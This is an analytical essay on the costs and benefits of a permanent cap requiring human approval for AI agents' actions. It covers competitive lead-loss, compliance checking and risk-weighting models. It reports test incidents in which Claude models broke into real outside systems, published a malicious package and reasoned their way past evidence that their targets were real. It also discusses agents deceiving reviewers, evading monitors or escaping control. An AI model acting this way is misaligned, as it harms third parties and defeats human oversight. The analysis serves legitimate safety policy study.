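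If a permanent cap makes a leader progress more slowly than its uncapped rivals, the leader will eventually lose its lead, however large. A leader can plan more easily for a temporary cap, since the loss is limited. For example, a leader that progressed at 80% of its rivals' pace for one year would lose 2.4 months of a three-month lead.

Estimates of real leads mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

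The gap seems to be wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers slightly older open models, reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei estimated in May that China as a whole was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

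Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true leads may be longer. Open-weight developers are not the same group as developers without a cap, but open-weight models matter here because someone who has downloaded one can run it without following any approval rule its maker recommends.

The formula assumes both paces stay constant and the cap slows the work of building better models. A cap only on payments or messages might barely affect that work. Above all, the formula assumes the rival doesn't learn from the leader. Rivals read published research and may train their models on a leader's outputs, so they can close a gap faster than they could through their own research alone. But once the leader slows, rivals have less to copy. A rival whose own research runs at 70% of the leader's old pace would not overtake a leader slowed by a cap to 80%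 of that pace, however quickly it copied.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates that put the gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a period in which both groups improved enormously. This fairly steady gap is consistent with a good deal of copying, but it could equally mean that both groups are working at the same pace. In that case, a capped leader would lose its lead on roughly the schedule in the table.

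### What has happened under pressure

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a wave of attackers using AI agents, the clearest recent example of actors with no cap. Their models are months behind the best but still dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Some open models also have few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

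A defender can respond to such attackers without giving up its cap by authorising actions in advance. Companies that build AI face a harder choice, and the change in Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can affect a promise that a company makes without its competitors doing the same.

Under the first version of that policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company replaced this commitment in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but says that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic now recommends safety measures for the whole industry but writes that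 it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. And if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own containment matches theirs. The first promise is much like the race model, in which a leader is as careful as its lead allows. It is also nearly the opposite of a permanent cap, because a competitor's progress can end the restraint even if nobody has learnt anything new about safety.

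Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, the early advocate of Tool AI, supported the change and considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

These promises may soon apply, if they don't already. The policy ties "highly capable" to a threshold that includes AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November company filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

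Twenty days later, without waiting for anyone, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay in training as well. So competition doesn't rule out restraint by one firm. But this was a leading firm's temporary choice, which it can reverse at any time, and the pause is too recent to show how much ground Anthropic will lose.

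Customers can also punish a firm for setting limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, a news report from October 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

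The dispute was about limits on use in general, of which sign-off was only one. But a supplier that insisted on a person approving each strike could meet the same response. A law such as the proposed Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would remove that problem because it would bind the military itself, so a supplier would gain nothing by dropping its own limits.

Firms that slow down together to avoid losing ground face a different obstacle, antitrust law. After Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slower pace, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed within hours (Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026). Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI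 and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The allegation is unproven, but the prospect of more such suits gives companies a reason to leave a shared cap to legislators.

### One rule for everyone

Most of this cost comes from adopting a cap alone. If a cap slows every developer equally, *r* is 1 and the leader never loses its lead. Supporters of permanent caps can therefore accept this argument about lost ground and conclude that the cap should be universal.

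An equal slowdown favours whoever is ahead. If everyone works at 80% of their former pace, a follower needs 3.75 months to do what used to take three. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and Trent compares the proposal to a moat. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it is more about who should write and enforce the rule than whether the rule would make people safer. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure can make the risks worse.

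One firm's rule might spread to others without a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that after a few of these messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that impose little burden. Anthropic's own policy promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safety measure only if the measure would burden Anthropic no more than it burdened the competitor, and even then the company won't necessarily delay a model. Rivals would find a cap that slows them by 20% much harder to copy than a testing method.

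The United States has a weaker shared framework. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

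People who want binding rules on AI disagree about whether one country's rules would be enough. Amodei proposes US legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improving AI, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

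The lead-loss formula supports Lifland on this point. A country with a 12-month lead, the top of Amodei's range from May, would still fall behind in five years if it worked at 80% of its rival's pace. A country that permanently capped the agents that do AI research would therefore need other countries to join in order to keep its lead, unless its rivals' progress depended heavily on copying.

### Checking that rivals comply

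Countries will join an agreement to cap autonomy only if they can tell whether the others are keeping to it, and a rule that agents must wait for approval is unusually hard to check from outside. A large training run needs a data centre full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which other countries can look for. An agent that waits for approval uses the same chips as one that doesn't, and someone can switch between them by changing a setting.

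*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. The methods also suit rules about large amounts of computing, so a small group running a downloaded model on a few machines could evade most of them.

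An inspector with access to an actor's records could learn a lot from a sample. If 1% of the actor's consequential actions skipped approval, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. But the actor could keep some agents on machines that the inspector doesn't know about. It could also comply only in form by having staff approve everything within seconds. Planting requests that staff should reject would expose this, if the actor's government allowed foreign inspectors to do so.

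Companies are closer to accepting inspection than governments are. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. For the United States and China, the concrete step Amodei mentions is a hotline for reporting incidents, through which each government would learn of some failures but couldn't check anything. Even among companies, Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether its conditional promises apply.

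Inspecting a rival's precautions could also reveal how capable it is. As Armstrong and colleagues describe, a leader that discovers a close competitor has a reason to cut its own precautions. They see agreements between teams as a way out of the race, but acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the necessary trust. A sensible inspection scheme would reveal as much as possible about approvals while disclosing as little as possible about what the agents can do.

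### Who gets hurt first

Supporters of a unilateral cap also reply that a rival may regret leaving unreliable agents uncapped. When Knight Capital's trading software failed, the loss fell on Knight rather than its competitors. In the invented example of 1,000 actions a week, a company with no checks did worse than one that required sign-off. As long as agents are that unreliable, an actor with a cap gains ground on rivals without one.

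The advantage disappears once the rival adds a good automated check. It also applies only to harm that falls on the agent's owner. OpenAI's agents broke out of its tests and hit Hugging Face, a different company. Trent quotes Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Most of that loss would fall on people who never used the agents, so fear of it would do little to restrain the owner.

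### The firm, the country and the world

A firm's loss from adopting a cap can be many times the world's. Suppose a firm loses $100 million in sales because its capped agents are slower, with $80 million going to domestic competitors and $20 million to foreign ones. The firm's country loses $20 million in sales. The world loses only the difference in value between what customers wanted and what they settled for, perhaps $5 million. The firm has an incentive to describe its $100 million loss as the price of safety, even though most of it is a transfer to other companies.

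A universal cap leaves no firm behind its competitors, but it reduces total output more than a cap on one firm does. If a cap slows a firm that does a tenth of an industry's AI work by 5%, the industry's output falls by at most 0.5%, and by less if competitors take over some of the work. If it slows every firm by 5%, output falls by 5%, at least ten times as much, because no uncapped firm can make up the difference.

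Besides sales, a country can lose a military or intelligence advantage to a rival, and it may be unable to buy that advantage back later. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states concerns this loss. The risk depends on what the cap covers. Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands gives rivals almost no advantage. But a country that caps the agents that do AI research could lose its lead within months, and a rival could easily promise the same cap and break it.

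## Weighing the cost against the tail risk

A firm can count the sales it loses to a rival, and a country can estimate how many months of its lead a cap would use up. Nobody can measure the catastrophe that a cap might prevent in the same way, yet anyone who accepts or rejects a cap has implicitly decided which loss is larger. The comparison fits on one line. A cap pays if:

*d* × *p* × *L* > *C*

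Here *p* is the annual chance that an agent causes a catastrophe through an action nobody approved, and *L* is the size of the loss. The cap removes a fraction *d* of that risk and prevents benefits worth *C* each year.

Suppose a broad cap costs $1.2 trillion a year, about 1% of world output, and a catastrophe would cost $10 quadrillion, or about 83 years of output. If the cap removes 90% of the risk, it is worth its cost when *p*, the yearly chance of catastrophe without the cap, exceeds 0.013%, or about one in 7,500. If it removes only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's trial, *p* has to exceed 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. Over a century, those yearly chances add up to about 1.3% and 8%.

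The figure for *L* is open to dispute, but most objections would raise it. It comes to about $1.2 million for each person alive, while US government agencies value an American life at around $10 million, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Applying that value to everyone would raise *L* to $83 quadrillion and lower the first threshold to about 0.0016% a year. Counting future generations would lower the threshold much further. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that governments don't need to count them, because standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

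### The share of the risk that a cap removes

Reviewers who stop 13.6% of dangerous commands in a coding trial may reduce the risk of catastrophe by a different percentage. They might stop almost no dangerous commands from an agent that disguises its requests, or far more than 13.6% if they had only a few serious requests to review.

The risk also depends on how many approvals an attack needs. If a catastrophe takes ten steps, each of which needs approval, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests has a 77% chance of stopping at least one. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful, because someone who believes a cover story at the first step will probably still believe it at the tenth. If the agent needs only one approval and can keep asking, even a reviewer who refuses 90% of the time has about an 88% chance of approving at least one of 20 requests.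 People could prevent this by shutting the agent down after its first dangerous request, provided they can tell such a request from an honest mistake.

Some dangerous actions would never reach a reviewer. If agents that get around the approval system account for half the risk, *d* can't exceed 0.5, however good the reviewers are.

Making the cap permanent may change *d* too. An agent with bad aims that expects supervision to end has a reason to behave well and wait. A permanent cap removes that reason, leaving the agent to deceive its reviewer, escape or give up. That could make the cap more effective, or it could prompt the agent to try to escape sooner. Nobody has measured *d* for an agent that plans around its reviewer, so 0.9 and 0.136 only illustrate how much the answer depends on *d*.

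### How likely a catastrophe is

Most published estimates of the risk are opinions. Jones cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The respondents' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was higher, at above 10%, because some respondents gave much larger numbers than most. Outside the survey, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence.

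These are the chances of a catastrophe happening ever, or over a long period, so they need to be converted before they can be used in the calculation.

| Total risk | Yearly risk if spread over 20 years | Yearly risk if spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.53% | 0.11% |

Most of these figures are above 0.013%, and about half are above 0.09%. But *p* covers only catastrophes that come from unapproved agent actions. Someone who uses AI to design a deadly virus would approve every step, so a sign-off rule would stop them only if someone else had to approve. If a quarter of a 5% risk comes from unapproved actions and is spread over a century, *p* is about 0.0126% a year, just below the lower threshold. So even someone who trusts the survey completely can't tell from it whether the cap is worthwhile.

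There is also little reason to trust it completely, because skill at building AI doesn't imply skill at forecasting an event that has never happened. Experience can't replace the forecasts either, because people would need about 22,500 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident from that record alone that *p* is below 0.013%.

### Four break-ins during tests

Smaller failures are more informative because they have already happened. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

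All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the January case, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

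Claude Mythos 5's behavior worried Anthropic the most. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. It then used a credential leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had said they believed their targets were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in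 ways that let it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

This is good evidence that agents can do serious unauthorised harm, and that a developer can miss the warning signs. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. There may have been few real incidents mainly because models seldom had the opportunity, so the small number does not mean that such behaviour is rare. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

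The incidents provide much less evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Each run involved a single model that kept to its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of concealment, coordination or goals of the model's own. This is careless behaviour, which a record of conduct can expose and developers may be able to train away. Two newer models took the harmful action in about 30% of simulated runs, but each time they had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on real systems. An agent trying to take control would have to do far more than break into a database, but it would also have a reason to hide.

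The incidents are evidence about *d* as well as *p*. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Claude Code's automated check, which doesn't see the model's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A human reviewer might have done badly too. The staff running the exercise also thought it was cut off from the internet, so they could easily have approved an upload to what they took for a copy of PyPI. A reviewer outside the exercise whose job was to check where each connection led would have had a better chance of catching the upload.

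### Counting years of life

The sum measures a cap's cost as lost output, but the cap's greatest harm may be deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the two risks in years of life. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years.

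Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it gives people more expected years than never launching it if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how long people would live and how they value distant years. If better medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each year 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years would be worth about 33 under Bostrom's formulas and 40 would be worth about 18, so the limit would fall to 44%. Both limits are far below 97%, but they are still very large risks.

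In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that most people would never accept such a gamble. Many care about more than how long they will live, including what happens to later generations. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a momentous step, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also finds it irresponsible to publish the calculation for existing people first and leave future generations for later work, since policymakers may act on the first calculation alone.

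Bostrom notes in a footnote that *x* could also be the share of people who die. Under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet it gives the same expected years per person as a 97% chance that everyone dies. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, risking everyone is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

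A defender can reply that deliberately killing people is worse than letting a risky technology go ahead, and that a lottery with a few winners is unfair in a way that a shared risk is not. Both distinctions are reasonable, but a defender who draws them concedes that years of life aren't all that matters. Bostrom himself writes that the analysis does not support any particular policy.

### Launching later

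The 97% figure also has little bearing on a cap, because it comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. He assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, which turns into a continuous rate *r*. With an initial risk *p*₀ and death rates of *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after it, the best delay in years is:

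*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting isn't worthwhile. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Delay is most useful when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, people die waiting for little benefit, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also considers tests that show how dangerous a system is. With such tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, and a revisable cap follows the same reasoning.

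He warns that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, so they postpone the launch each time its date arrives. A revisable cap could become permanent in the same way if its reviewers never find the evidence good enough.

Under a permanent cap, AI systems could still propose drugs and plan trials, with people approving the steps that matter, so patients might get the same cures later. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A one-year delay would lead to at most about 62 million additional deaths, or 0.75% of people alive, and fewer if the cures couldn't prevent every death. If all lives count equally, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points.

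Suppose a cap delays the cures by one year and then removes 90% of the yearly risk of catastrophe, *p*, for a century. If the population stays constant and a catastrophe would kill everyone, the cap prevents more deaths than the delay causes once *p* exceeds about 0.008%. If the cap removes only 13.6% of the risk, *p* must exceed about 0.055%. A ten-year delay would multiply both thresholds by ten.

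The delay could be short. In the earlier drug-development example, waiting for sign-off made the project about 2% longer. Adding 2% to ten years of research would delay it by about ten weeks, which would mean at most 12 million deaths. This would be a terrible loss, but a 0.15% chance of everyone dying has the same expected death toll, and 0.15% is far below 97%.

### What extra wealth is worth

Even vast wealth may not justify much risk, because people gain less from each further increase. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

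Jones starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If γ is 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 on his scale. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, and infinite consumption only to 7. A person who dies loses all 6, so a small risk of death can outweigh a huge increase in consumption.

In his main comparison, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. He also considers AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and AI that raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate.

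| γ | Highest acceptable risk with 10% growth | With infinite consumption | With 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does, because the ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply to extra years of life. If γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk almost sixfold. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on medicine, though the acceptable risk stays well below 97%.

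Jones compares using AI with doing without it, whereas a cap gives up only part of the benefit, so the better capped AI performs, the less risk it makes sense to take by removing the cap. If γ is 2 and the death rate doesn't change, his formula implies that infinite consumption justifies a 7.1% risk when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2%. The acceptable risk falls to 4.8% if capped AI would raise growth to 4%, and to 2.9% if it would raise growth to 8%. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to allow for pauses and for growth without advanced AI, and likewise finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

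The medical benefit shrinks in the same way. If AI would halve the death rate with or without a cap, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption is about 6%, compared with 30% if only uncapped AI could do it. Someone who thinks a cap would prevent the cures should therefore accept much more risk than someone who thinks it would delay them by a few months.

### When the worst case dominates

So far *L* has been a fixed number, but nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for climate change, in work on fat tails, where the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of losing at least $1 trillion, and each tenfold increase in the loss is ten times rarer. Losses of $10 trillion to $100 trillion then add as much to the expected loss as losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Each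 larger tenfold range adds the same amount again, so the total grows without limit as an analyst includes worse disasters. If each tenfold increase were 100 times rarer, each range would add only a tenth as much as the one before, and the total would approach a finite limit.

Weitzman (2008) shows in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that learning from a limited record can produce a tail so fat that the expected harm is infinite, a result he calls the dismal theorem. Past observations provide plenty of evidence about common outcomes but very little about outcomes more extreme than any seen so far. To get a finite answer, the analyst has to assume a limit on how bad the worst case could be, and the result depends mostly on that assumption.

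Weitzman gives an example with a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If he treats it as equivalent to consumption falling to a thousandth of its present level, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. By the same reasoning, the figure is about 33% for a fall to a hundredth and 98% for a fall to a ten-thousandth. The probability is the same each time, so the results differ only because of an assumption about severity that nobody can test.

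He included "runaway computer systems" among the disasters that might be comparable to extreme climate change, though he found none of them nearly as worrying. AI has since become a more plausible case for his argument, because there is no long record of powerful agents to learn from. Supporters of a permanent cap can use the theorem to reject a small estimate of *p* × *L* that ignores the worst outcomes.

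The same argument would justify almost any precaution, as Nordhaus (2010) points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Suppose people could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, they should pay even if the probability of impact had a million zeros after the decimal point. People don't behave this way, and Nordhaus thinks a realistic model should treat catastrophe as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

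Nordhaus also doubts that the tails are fat enough. In his simplified version, the theorem applies only if risk aversion (γ, as in Jones's model) exceeds 1 plus a number that is smaller for fatter tails. He estimated that number from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4 for economic disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst, so γ would have to be above roughly 5 or 3.4. Jones's values of 2 and 3 are below both thresholds.

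Those economic disasters are weak evidence about AI, though. Wars and revolutions ruined single countries, and outsiders could help them recover. A permanent loss of control over AI might leave no outsiders to help. Nordhaus is more convincing about infinite losses than about how small a finite loss might be, and he still urges careful attention to extreme events, including "robotic enslavement".

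His most useful point for the debate over caps is that a terrible outcome matters to a decision only if the decision can change its probability. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect which policy to choose. Similarly, if a sufficiently capable agent could always get around its reviewers, *d* would be zero for the worst outcomes. A larger *L* would then be no reason to keep the cap, although it might be a strong reason not to build the agent.

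### Danger from going slowly

A cap could also add to the risk if it slows technology that protects people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a world that passes through a dangerous period before it becomes safe. In their model, faster growth shortens that period. It also makes people richer, and therefore willing to give up more consumption for safety.

Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction until better technology removes them in 50 years. A cap that stretched this period to 55 years would add about 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the cap removed 90% of the danger from agents throughout the 55 years, *p* would have to exceed 0.01% a year to offset that added risk.

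This argument is strongest against slowing all technology equally. A cap on agents might slow the most dangerous work more than it slows vaccines or disease monitoring, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speeding up only some technologies can raise the total risk. Their result also doesn't always hold when the danger comes from introducing a new technology rather than living with it. Exempting defensive research would strengthen the case for a cap, although the same biological knowledge can often be used for both defence and attack.

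### Which inputs flip the answer

The table uses the sum in dollars again and changes one input at a time from the first example, where *d* is 0.9, *C* is $1.2 trillion and *L* is $10 quadrillion.

| Change | The cap pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.013% a year |
| *L* is $83 quadrillion | 0.0016% |
| *C* is $12 billion, as it might be for a short list | 0.00013% |
| *C* is $12 trillion, or 10% of output | 0.13% |
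| *d* is 0.136 | 0.09% |
| *d* is 0.006 | 2% |

The last row compares the cap with its best alternative, the automated check alone. In Anthropic's trial, adding human reviewers to the automated check raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. If the cap added that little protection against catastrophe and still cost $1.2 trillion a year more than the automated check, *p* would have to exceed 2% a year for the cap to be worthwhile. Few of the survey's respondents can have believed the risk was that high, since it would add up to 87% over a century. But a strategic agent might fool an automated check much more often than it fooled people, in which case the reviewers would add far more protection.

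Even if a cap on a short list of actions removed only a tenth as much risk as the broad cap, it would be justified once *p* exceeded 0.0013% a year. Someone can therefore reject a cap on every consequential action and support a narrow one with the same estimate of the risk.

The money might also buy more safety elsewhere. Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, assuming spending can remove at most half of it. His main estimate is about 16% of output a year, even without counting future generations. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the average was about 8%, but the best amount was zero in a third of them because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. A broad cap that costs 1% of output isn't extravagant by this standard, but it is still a poor choice if spending the same sum on research or better monitoring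 would remove more of the risk.

A permanent cap also has to remain worth its cost as the inputs change. Suppose *p* starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 5% a year as people learn to make agents safer. With the first example's figures, the cap's cost exceeds its benefit after about 39 years. If *C* also doubles every ten years because better agents do more valuable work, this happens after about 17 years. If *C* doubles at that rate but *p* never falls, it happens after about 29 years. But *L* may grow too, since a richer world has more to lose. If *p* stays at 0.1% and *L* doubles as often as *C* does, the cap's benefit always exceeds its cost.
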